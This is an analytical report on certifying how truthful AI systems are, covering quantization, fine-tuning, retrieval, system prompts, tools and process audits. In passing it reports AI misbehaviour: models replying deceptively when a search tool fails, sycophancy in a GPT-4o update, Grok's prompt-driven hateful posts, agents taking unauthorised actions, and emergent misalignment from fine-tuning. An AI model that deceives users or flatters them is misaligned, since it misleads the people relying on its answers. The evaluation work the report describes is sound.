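Four-bit versions usually stayed close to the original, but Qwen's score on joined statements fell 18 points with one 4-bit method and did not fall with the other. A certificate that specified "4-bit" without the method would cover both versions. On TruthfulQA's open questions, the share of truthful answers fell by less than one point for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits and by more than three for an older Llama model.

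Tasks that depend on exact recall can suffer more. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models invented the names of software packages moderately more often at 8 bits and dramatically more often at 4. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could recall the latest value of a fact that had changed several times. All three models lost less recall at 8 bits than at 4, and one had no detectable loss at 8. This is a general test of recall, but a medicines assistant that gave an old dose as the current one would be stating a falsehood.

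*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) likewise reports typical losses of 1–4% in general accuracy, with exceptions as large as 17% on one task for an 8-bit model. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) set aside a separate group of facts that models recalled correctly at 16 bits but wrongly at 4. In that paper, every model failed when compressed to 2 bits with the GPTQ rounding method, whereas Fu and colleagues' large Llama remained accurate at 2 bits with AQLM, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether a compressed model is still good enough.

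### Fine-tuning that preserves or improves accuracy

Some fine-tuned versions are more truthful than the models they came from. GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA after training on human ratings, and some of the cold models made fewer errors than the originals. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used signals inside the model to select training text that was more likely to be true. Models trained this way in one domain, such as biographies, also became more factual in others. Training on randomly shortened text also helped, but less, so some of the gain probably came from making fewer claims.

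*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to meet a requested level of factuality. Asking the model for more certain answers reliably made them more accurate only after this training. The method trades off accuracy against the amount of information in an answer, which is another reason for a certificate to report how much a system leaves unanswered.

Other methods aim to limit the damage when a model is trained for another purpose. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of accuracy on previously known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Adjusting only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, also protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples,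 both methods left the model more accurate on known facts than it was at the start. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reduced the loss on TruthfulQA in a small Qwen model by varying the size of the training steps.

LoRA offered much less protection than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tested LoRA at several ranks, alongside other methods that restrict changes to the weights, and found final accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, while self-distillation reached 91%. These results are for small models. A certifier would also need to confirm that a company had used the protective method.

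### The next run of the same recipe

A company that repeats its training exactly may still get a different model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a model recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the base model, data, procedure, settings and software. A checkpoint is the model that one run produces. In the paper's experiments, a random seed determined which examples each run drew from a fixed pool, their order, the starting values of any new weights, and which connections the software temporarily switched off during training.

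The study covered 36 training recipes, each run 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. Nearly all the models trained were hallucination detectors, which classify another system's answer as supported or invented, so most of the evidence isn't about the truthfulness of chat models. One recipe trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 2,000 examples. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70. The mean was 0.88, though almost no individual run scored near that. A failed detector may flag nothing, which would look the same as if the application had no hallucinations.

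Another recipe trained Qwen3 14B to write answers, which is closer to what a chat assistant does. The mean score was 0.75, but 7 of 59 runs fell below the 0.70 threshold.

For truthfulness, the corresponding quantity would be

β = the probability that a new run produces a model whose falsehood rate F exceeds the certified limit.

Testing one checkpoint estimates F for that checkpoint but reveals very little about β. If N independent runs all pass, a laboratory can claim with confidence 1 − δ that β is no higher than b, provided that

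N ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − b).

Showing with 90% confidence that at most 10% of training runs fail takes 22 runs without a failure. Showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail takes 459. Choi and colleagues propose publishing this evidence on a recipe card. The card records the required score, the tolerated share of failures, every run including discarded ones, and an upper bound on the failure rate β. If a recipe fails in 3 of 59 runs, its observed failure rate is 5% but the upper bound is 11%, so the card would not support a claim that at most 10% of runs fail. Among 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face, they found none whose documentation reported how often training failed, and only three with results from more than one run.

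Changing a recipe's data makes it a new recipe. A detector recipe that never failed in 59 runs on question-answering data failed in 20 of 29 runs when adapted to dialogue. A fine-tuning service that trains a model for each customer therefore can't rely on the failure rate from its own demonstration data. The time needed to produce a card varies with the model. The 59 runs took under seven minutes for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3 14B, but most companies couldn't feasibly repeat a large commercial training job 59 times.

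### Three rules for derivatives

Under the strictest rule, a certificate would cover the original weights but no altered version. This rule is easy to apply because anyone with both files can compare them without judging whether a change is important. But it would treat a harmless 4-bit copy the same as a model trained on bad medical advice, and if a developer corrected a wrong dose in a model's answers, the corrected version would not be covered. Without a practical way to certify new versions, many models in use would have no certificate.

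Under a second rule, derivatives would inherit the certificate if the change stayed within stated limits. This would be the cheapest arrangement for small companies, and it works if a certifier can find a limit that predicts the effect on truthfulness. The obvious candidates predict it poorly. Training on a few thousand replies raised error rates in Ibrahim and colleagues' models, and 1% of bad data lowered honesty in one of Hu and colleagues' models. A limit on the number of trained weights would also be unreliable, since Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with adapters of rank 1. The EU uses training compute to decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, but compute measures the effort put into a change rather than its effect on truthfulness. If the rule required only an unchanged MMLU score, most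 of the warm models would have passed.

A limit on how far the model's answer probabilities may move is more promising, because self-distillation works by restricting that movement. But nobody has yet shown that a particular amount of movement keeps F below a particular limit. The laboratory would also have to measure the movement on relevant questions, and choosing those questions and comparing the two models on them is already much of the work of a new test.

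The third rule is to test each derivative. The company that makes the change pays for the test, and it also holds the new weights and knows what it trained on. Large losses can be detected with few questions. Suppose a laboratory requires no false answers in 300 questions to support a limit of 1%, and fine-tuning has raised F to 8%. The chance that the derivative passes is 0.92³⁰⁰, or about one in a hundred billion. Even a preliminary check with 50 questions would miss the problem only about 1.5% of the time. Small losses still require the full test, and both calculations assume that the questions resemble real use. For the pharmacy, the test should include questions from worried customers and from customers who already believe something false.

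Testing each derivative is the best default on this evidence. A certificate could also list compressed versions, by precision and method, if the laboratory had tested those exact files alongside the original. A company that retrains every month would need to test each month's checkpoint before releasing it, even with an excellent recipe card, because a recipe that fails one time in a hundred can fail in any month. The card would help the company decide whether to keep using the recipe and how many spare runs to plan for.

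## Do retrieval, system prompts and tools change how truthful a system is?

Retrieval, system prompts and tools can each change how often a system makes false statements, even when the model's weights stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from tests that change one of these parts and keep the same model. Such tests are rare outside developers' own reports. Most independent studies examine finished products, where an outsider can't easily tell which part caused an error.

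### The same model with and without web search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the same models with web search on and off. The models wrote biographies for the FActScore benchmark and detailed answers about concepts or objects such as people and places for LongFact. OpenAI had another of its models, o3, list the factual claims in each answer and check them online. The percentages of false claims below come from the card's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

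| Test | GPT-5 thinking, search off | GPT-5 thinking, search on | o3, search off | o3, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Search removed about three quarters of o3's false claims in biographies but only about a quarter of those about concepts. Search probably helps more with biographies because they depend on dates and places, which models recall poorly but can find stated plainly on web pages. Even with search, o3 made more false claims in biographies than GPT-5 thinking did without it, so a certifier could not predict the result from the model alone or the search setting alone.

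These rates are per claim. If an answer makes twenty claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A certificate therefore has to state whether its limit applies to claims or to answers.

Error rates were also higher on more realistic questions. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search on, 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The grading differed from that of the public tests, which may explain some of the gap. A language model did the grading here too, and human checkers agreed with 75% of its factual judgements. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the checkers did. Even so, a laboratory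 would need a better-tested grader before certifying a limit of 1%.

Later figures are harder to use for measuring the effect of search. VentureBeat reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, reduced hallucinations on high-stakes questions by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without. Both figures are improvements over an earlier model, so they don't measure how much search itself helped. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law and finance, with search on. In the cards for GPT-5.6's August update and GPT-6 Astra, the text on hallucinations doesn't separate results with search from results without it.

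A company that builds on a model may not get the configuration that produced the better figure. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its programming interface do not. An article republished by Human Progress quotes a researcher, Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations* explains that Anthropic ran the factual tests of Claude Mythos Preview without search or other tools. The pharmacy chain's assistant retrieves passages from the chain's own leaflets, so it matches neither the web-search setup nor the one without tools.

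### When retrieval adds falsehoods

Retrieval helps only when it finds the right passage often enough. Let r be the share of questions for which the retrieved passages contain the correct answer, a the falsehood rate on those questions, and b the falsehood rate on the rest. Then

F = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the pharmacy's model would answer 5% of questions falsely without any documents. With retrieval, it gets a relevant leaflet for 90% of questions (r) and answers 1% of those falsely (a). It answers 20% of the rest falsely (b), because an irrelevant leaflet often misleads it. The overall rate of false answers, F, is then 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%, which is better than having no documents. If the leaflets become outdated and r falls to 70%, F rises to 0.7% + 6.0% = 6.7%, which is worse than having none. How the model uses documents also affects a and b. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 Instant as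 better than its predecessor at weighing web results against its own knowledge, so a new model could do better or worse with the same leaflets.

The best-known early test of retrieval was in legal research. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer from databases of real law, on just over 200 questions. A response counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Two tools hallucinated on about 17% of questions and another on about 33%, while GPT-4 without a legal database did so on 43%. Retrieval seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the vendors may not have used the same version of GPT-4. Some wrong answers relied on real cases that a higher court had overruled or that came from the wrong jurisdiction.

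The products have since changed, and general assistants can now search the web too. In an October 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT with web search all scored around 80% for accuracy. A vendor's claim to use a legal database is therefore weak evidence that its product is more truthful than a general assistant.

The open web also contains pages written to mislead. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online, using neutral questions, leading questions and requests a propagandist might make. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of replies, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent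 events but also exposes them to unreliable sites.

Part of the increase came from fewer refusals. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of questions and repeated the false claim in 18%, which is 26% of the replies that gave an answer. In 2025 that share rose to 35%, so answers also became less reliable. The models changed during the year too, so the audits can't show how much of this came from search. The audit questions are also much more hostile than most questions a pharmacy receives.

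AI assistants also make errors when answering ordinary questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. Sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading citations, were the most common and were serious in 31% of replies. Major inaccuracies, the category closest to falsehood, appeared in 20%. A truthfulness certificate would have to specify whether a true statement with a false citation counts as an error. It probably should count, because a citation claims that the source supports the statement, and that claim can be false.

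### Instructions that change the answers

System prompts often contain instructions about style. In 2025, Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found in its Phare benchmark that most models became less reliable when the system prompt asked for short answers. In the worst cases, their scores for resisting hallucination fell by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. For example, if a customer asks why doctors recommend a drug that they actually warn against, an assistant limited to one sentence may give a reason instead of correcting the mistake.

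Shorter answers aren't always less truthful, since some fine-tuned models became more factual partly by making fewer claims. Brevity may therefore help when a longer answer would include a lot of uncertain detail, and hurt when the question contains a mistake. The pharmacy would have to test its instruction on the mix of questions it receives.

Output requirements in the prompt had a much larger effect in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 Thinking. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, the model still tried to answer 54% of the time if the prompt left the form of the answer open, and 88.8% of the time if the prompt set strict requirements, such as outputting only an integer. GPT-5.1 Thinking tried to answer about 34% of the time in both cases. The models had no basis for these answers, but some could be right by luck, so the percentages aren't falsehood rates. An operator who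 switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and kept a strict output format could therefore have introduced a problem whose full extent wouldn't show up in tests of the old model, or of the new one with a looser format.

Instructions can also improve behaviour, and the size of the effect again depends on the model. OpenAI tested agents on office tasks with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test measured actions rather than truthfulness, but it suggests that a certifier shouldn't assume a system prompt adds the same amount to every model's score.

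However, OpenAI has observed that system prompts are easy to change but affect outputs less than further training does. It said this after a 2025 update made GPT-4o too eager to please, which led OpenAI to restore the previous version and adjust its system prompt. Because the observation concerns sycophancy and compares typical effects, a certifier can't rely on it to judge a particular prompt, especially one that tells the model what to conceal.

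### Grok's system prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI traced three well-known failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to instructions or code outside the model. Two of them involved the system prompt. In February, users found that the prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, and it began to publish its prompts.

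In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed new code that fed old instructions to the bot for sixteen hours, and said the change was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders have only the company's account. If that account is accurate, a certificate for the model's weights would have remained technically correct throughout all three episodes.

The July posts were mainly hateful, which is a different fault from stating falsehoods. The February instruction matters more to a certifier because it excluded evidence on one subject. A general test with a few thousand questions might include none on that subject, but anyone reading the prompt would notice the instruction immediately.

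### Auditing the text of a prompt

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. They classified instructions as protecting users or working against them in eight areas, including truthfulness, privacy and the safety of actions. A language model proposed the classifications, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions, counting an instruction as problematic only if all three agreed.

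Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, and 13 had one that worked against truthfulness. One prompt included an instruction to ignore nonsensical commands without telling the user. More than 90% of the products had instructions that favoured truthfulness, such as never to make things up, so helpful and harmful instructions often appeared in the same prompt.

The figure of 13 may be too low for a certifier's purposes. Lin and colleagues class an order never to admit to being an AI under identity. They use the safety of actions category for an order to assume that a command succeeded when its expected output is missing. Both orders could lead an assistant to state falsehoods. They also excluded instructions that define a product's basic function, but a product designed to play a human character may routinely make false statements.

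The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed text, so some may be outdated or incomplete. Lin and colleagues found a second copy of the prompt for 50 products in a separate collection, and the two copies overlapped by more than 70% for 22 of them. Companies whose prompts are hard to extract are probably under-represented. The paper also reports 3,249 instructions in its abstract but 2,420 classifications in its description of the data.

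Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before release and certify those that meet a standard. This would take much less work than judging thousands of answers, and it could find a rare instruction that random questions would miss. But Lin and colleagues audited the text of the prompts and did not measure the answers. Giskard found that a harmless-looking request for short replies made most models less reliable, and nobody can tell from reading an order never to lie whether the model will comply. A prompt audit can therefore support a test of the application but can't replace it.

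### Tools, filters and the software around the model

An assistant can also deceive users when a tool it depends on fails. OpenAI tests for this by asking a model questions that require web search and making every search return an error. In OpenAI's 2025 results, o3 replied deceptively in 61% of these cases and GPT-5 thinking in 11%. OpenAI later tested questions for which no search tool was available. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. The tests of Sol and Astra left out a standard set of instructions that OpenAI includes in its own products to discourage such behaviour. A customer who doesn't write similar instructions may see behaviour closer to that in the tests than to that of ChatGPT.

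The pharmacy's laboratory could run the same kind of test by disconnecting the stock system and asking whether a branch has a certain inhaler. The reply "yes, two in stock" would be a falsehood that a test with working tools would never reveal. Outages may be rare, but a certificate should state whether the tests included them.

Filters change F by withholding answers. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are false, and a filter blocks 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. F then falls from 5% to 2% of all questions, although the model hasn't changed. The assistant also leaves 7.75% of questions unanswered, because the filter blocks false answers to 3% of questions and true answers to 4.75%. Developers already rely on filters for other faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on tests of sexual content, and that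 an additional safeguard outside the model is meant to keep graphic material from reaching users. Users' experience depends on both the model and the safeguard, so a test of the model alone would be incomplete.

One application may also use several models. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, software called a router sent each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller models took over when users reached their usage limits. The router continued to learn from users' behaviour. With search on, 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the reasoning model's contained a major error. If the router sent 70% of questions to the fast model, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 11.6% + 0.3 × 4.8% = 9.6%. At 90%, it would be 10.9%, which would exceed a limit of 10%. This calculation illustrates how a router can matter as much as a model, though it assumes that each model's error rate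 stays the same whichever questions it receives, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Users can change the settings as well. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers a slider for how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into a reply. A certificate for such an application needs a result for each setting users can choose, or at least for the one with the worst result.

The most dramatic recent effect of surrounding software comes from a test of reasoning, not truthfulness. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it has to work out. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing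 what the model keeps in view over a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites the 99.9%. Long puzzles depend on such features much more than a question about ibuprofen does, so a certifier shouldn't expect a 37-point gap in a falsehood rate, but the result is still a good reason to record the harness along with the model's name.

### The case for certifying the application

A customer reads the application's answer, which depends on every part described above. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, argue on similar grounds that a certifier should vouch for how an application behaves. In their privacy example, an attacker can sometimes work out from a model's predictions whether a person's record was in the training data. The attack fails if the application reveals only the final label, even though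 the model itself is no more private.

They would still examine the training data, the training process and the model separately, because a fault in one can explain a failure in another. Their worked example is a program that detects malicious software. Its training data passes inspection, but its training process fails because it leaves out two protective techniques, and the finished model misses every disguised attack. For truthfulness, a laboratory could likewise inspect the prompt, the documents and the model separately, and still base the verdict on the application's answers.

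If certificates for an application's parts could be combined, a certifier would not need to test each application. Anisetti and colleagues describe earlier schemes that did this for ordinary software, whose components behave predictably, but they leave the problem open for machine learning. The tests of GPT-5.2 and of OpenAI's approval policy suggest why it is hard. The same instruction had a large effect on one model and almost none on another, so a certifier could not tell from separate certificates for the prompt and the model how the two would behave together.

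Operators can also be held legally responsible for false statements their applications make. Lin and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The tribunal held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. An operator liable for an application has a reason to pay for testing it and can correct the application's documents and instructions.

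An application also has a narrower purpose than a general-purpose model, so a laboratory can test it more specifically. It can draw questions from the pharmacy's real conversations, with customers' consent, and spend most of its effort on doses and drug interactions.

### Objections and partial answers

There are far more applications than models, and each would need its own test. The time a test takes depends heavily on the limit. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to judge an answer, judging the 300 answers needed to support a limit of 1% takes 15 hours, and judging the 3,000 needed for 0.1% takes 150 hours. A small chain could probably afford the shorter test every year but not the longer one. An automatic grader would reduce the time needed, provided that the laboratory checked a sample of the grader's judgements and allowed for its errors.

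Many small companies buy nearly identical assistants from the same vendor. A laboratory could test the vendor's product thoroughly and then run a shorter test of each customer's documents and instructions. This would be reasonable if customers could change only a few specified things, but not if they could write their own system prompts, since a single sentence there can have large effects.

Changing documents pose a harder problem. If the pharmacy replaces 50 of its 5,000 leaflets each week, up to a tenth of them may be new after ten weeks. A certificate tied to one exact set of documents would expire almost at once, but ignoring the documents would omit a main cause of falsehoods. As a compromise, the certificate could name the permitted sources and the procedure for updating them. The laboratory could also remove or replace the relevant leaflets before asking some questions, to measure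 how the assistant behaves when retrieval fails (b in the formula above).

The share of customers' questions that draw on changed leaflets also limits how much F can rise. If that share is 2%, and the assistant answers all other questions as before, F can rise by at most two percentage points. A company could estimate the share from its records without judging any answers. This limit doesn't help with an assistant that searches the open web, where any page may change at any time and nobody tells the operator. A certificate for such an assistant can cover the search method and the date of the test, but the laboratory can't reproduce the test exactly.

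Operators also lack access to the model, and the pharmacy chain may not know exactly which model it is using. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ChatGPT but the July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Lack of access is less of a problem for measuring truthfulness than for investigating its causes, because a laboratory can estimate F from the answers alone. It is a bigger problem for keeping a certificate valid, because the chain can't promise that a model on someone else's computers will stay the same. An operator would need a commitment from the provider, and small customers have little power to demand one.

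Application tests often miss rare faults in the model itself, so a laboratory should begin with the results of any test of the general-purpose model. But a public claim such as "this assistant gives false answers to fewer than 1% of questions" describes the application, so only a test of the application can support it.

### Schemes that name an application or agent

Existing schemes differ in how precisely they identify the application. AIUC-1 leaves the vendor to define the agent. The certificates that Lin and colleagues propose would name a system prompt, which is only one part of an application, so an operator could pass the audit and then use the same prompt with a weaker model.

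Singapore has tested AI applications as companies use them. In 2025 the government-backed AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The tests covered specific uses, such as summarising medical reports in a hospital, and some testers examined intermediate steps as well as final answers. The organisers advised others to decide which risks matter in their own setting, and warned that suitable test data rarely exists beforehand. The pilot produced lessons and test methods but no certificates. Each team chose its own measures, so the results can't be used to compare how often the applications produced falsehoods.

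China's rules for public generative AI services treat models separately from the services that use them. A company that offers its own model to the public must pass a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator. A company whose application uses a model that someone else has already filed completes a simpler registration with a local office and must display the model's name and filing number. The assessments mainly concern security and prohibited content. The rules also require providers to improve accuracy, but they set no maximum rate of false statements.

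The Chinese arrangement is a useful format for a truthfulness certificate because the application's record refers to a separate record for the model. A pharmacy's certificate could likewise identify the assistant, its system prompt and its permitted documents, and cite the underlying model's test results. But the simpler registration would be a poor precedent for the test itself, because it exempts the application from much of the scrutiny on the ground that someone has already examined the model.

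## Can the developer's processes be certified instead?

A certificate for a developer's processes can't replace a test of the system's answers, but it can cover faults that the test misses and may justify shorter tests. To certify a product such as the pharmacy's assistant, a laboratory might ask it several hundred questions and count the false answers. To certify a management system, an auditor examines the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its work. At the pharmacy chain, the auditor might ask who approves changes to the system prompt, whether anyone tests them first, and what staff do when a customer reports a wrong dose.

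Processes usually change more slowly than products. The chain may replace dozens of leaflets every week and still follow the same procedure for checking them. Some of the failures described earlier were also failures of process. By xAI's account, one employee could change Grok's system prompt without approval, and did. An auditor could have found this weakness beforehand by asking who had access to the prompt.

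### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the international standard for AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds rules for the bodies that certify companies against it. Many of those rules appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to check certifiers.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper, including the company's AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. They see only a sample of the evidence and must state this in a disclaimer in their report.

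The company proposes the scope in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company may have several roles. The pharmacy chain, for example, is a customer of the model's provider and also provides an assistant. Its risk assessment would have to cover its dependence on the model's provider, but its auditors wouldn't audit that provider. The certificate lists the version of the statement, but the certifier generally has to keep the statement itself confidential unless the company publishes it. A customer may therefore know that a company has a certificate without knowing which controls it covers.

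The certificate normally runs for three years. The auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within twelve months of certification, and audit the whole management system again in the third year. Each surveillance audit covers complaints, the company's internal audits, its progress on earlier faults, and any changes. Between audits, the company must promptly report anything that could affect the management system, such as a new owner, new key staff or a major change of process. A new model version isn't among the listed examples, though it could change many of the assistant's answers without changing the management system. The certifier may make short-notice visits after complaints or changes, and can suspend the certificate.

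ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum falsehood rate. The auditors check whether the company has achieved its own objectives, so a limit applies only if the company sets one. If the pharmacy chain aimed for fewer than 2% false answers, the auditors would look for evidence that it had succeeded, but a chain that aimed for fewer than 20% could earn the same certificate.

The rules are also meant to stop customers from reading too much into the certificate. It must state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The company may not use the certifier's mark in any way that people could take as approval of a product. The chain could mention its certified management system on its corporate website, but a badge beside the assistant's answers would probably break this rule.

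### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent five years exploring how far it could rely on appraising the maker when regulating medical software, such as an app that helps to diagnose a disease. The traditional approach is to review each product. In the Pre-Cert pilot, launched in 2017, the agency considered appraising the maker's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" first, giving its products a shorter review, and then monitoring how they performed in use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes FDA official O'Leary describing the aim as replacing occasional oversight with more continuous oversight that draws on knowledge of the organisation.

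The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how the agency met software engineers, security staff, clinical specialists and others at the participating companies. From these meetings, public comments and the literature, it collected 250 indicators and metrics in nine categories, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). The agency learned more from indicators of how well processes worked over time than from written procedures alone. A truthfulness auditor would likewise learn more from counting the false answers a company found and corrected than from reading its rule that staff should correct them.

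The FDA also used applications it had already reviewed to explore whether a summary of the appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. A summary was workable if it only stated that the company was precertified, which the reviewer would simply accept, or if it gave a detailed account for the reviewer to examine in depth. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal. Early appraisals also had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

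US law then restricted the pilot. The FDA limited it to nine companies because an agency needs special approval to collect identical information from ten or more. It could formally apply the new approach only to devices on the De Novo route to market, which is for new types of device. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot, and it couldn't require participants to provide extra information. These limits left few devices available, and the FDA concluded that the approach was impractical without new powers from Congress.

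So few devices went through the pilot that it provides little evidence on whether well-run companies make safer software. The FDA could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal of the company would be enough. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, it concluded that an appraisal could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. But it thought a robust appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and limit the rest to what the appraisal couldn't reveal. A falsehood rate is closer to clinical performance than to record-keeping, so by the same reasoning a laboratory would still have to measure it in the product. Silverman, who once headed the FDA's compliance work on medical devices, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that precertification deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

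### Software updates for vehicles

Vehicle regulators require approval of both the process and the product. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates for cars, lorries and other vehicles, requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the processes by which it prepares, records and delivers updates. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the approval authority may check compliance at any time. The regulation's certificate template has spaces for the manufacturer's name and address but none for a vehicle.

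The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, enclosing the process certificate and supplying a vehicle. The authority or its technical service tests the vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has put its documented measures into practice. This approval covers how the vehicle handles updates. Vehicles need separate approvals under other UN regulations for steering, braking and so on.

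A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links these approvals to the software. The manufacturer defines an RXSWIN for the software that matters for approval under another regulation, such as the one on steering, and the X stands for that regulation's number. The manufacturer must record the software versions each RXSWIN covers, along with check values that reveal alterations, and be able to verify that the versions on a vehicle match those records. The rules also count a change to configuration parameters as an update.

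For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether any of them are type-approved, and whether it asked for approval. It must also consider whether a modification would leave the vehicle outside the existing test results, which resembles the EU AI Act's test for a substantial modification. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal to list on each process certificate the series of amendments it satisfies, because new requirements may force a manufacturer to change its management system.

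The pharmacy's certificate could use a similar identifier for the model version, system prompt, retrieval settings and filters together. Whenever the chain changed any of these, it would update the record behind the identifier and decide whether the old test results still applied.

That decision is harder for a language model than for a car. Engineers can often trace whether an update alters the steering software. Training a model to sound warmer seems to change only its style, but it made Ibrahim and colleagues' models less accurate, so the process would have to include testing accuracy after such a change. A carmaker also applies for approval of the whole vehicle, while responsibility for the assistant is split between the chain and a provider that may not know about the certificate.

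### Audits of AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the developers of the most capable models as whole organisations, with access to confidential information. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor studies one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system or company. Risks also arise from computing hardware, company decision-making and models used only internally. The proposal concerns safety and security rather than truthfulness, but its four risk categories include unreliable behaviour, and its examples of harmful failures include false medical information.

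Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible. If a truthfulness certificate relied on a process audit, its readers would need to know the audit's level, because a developer can describe excellent procedures that it doesn't follow.

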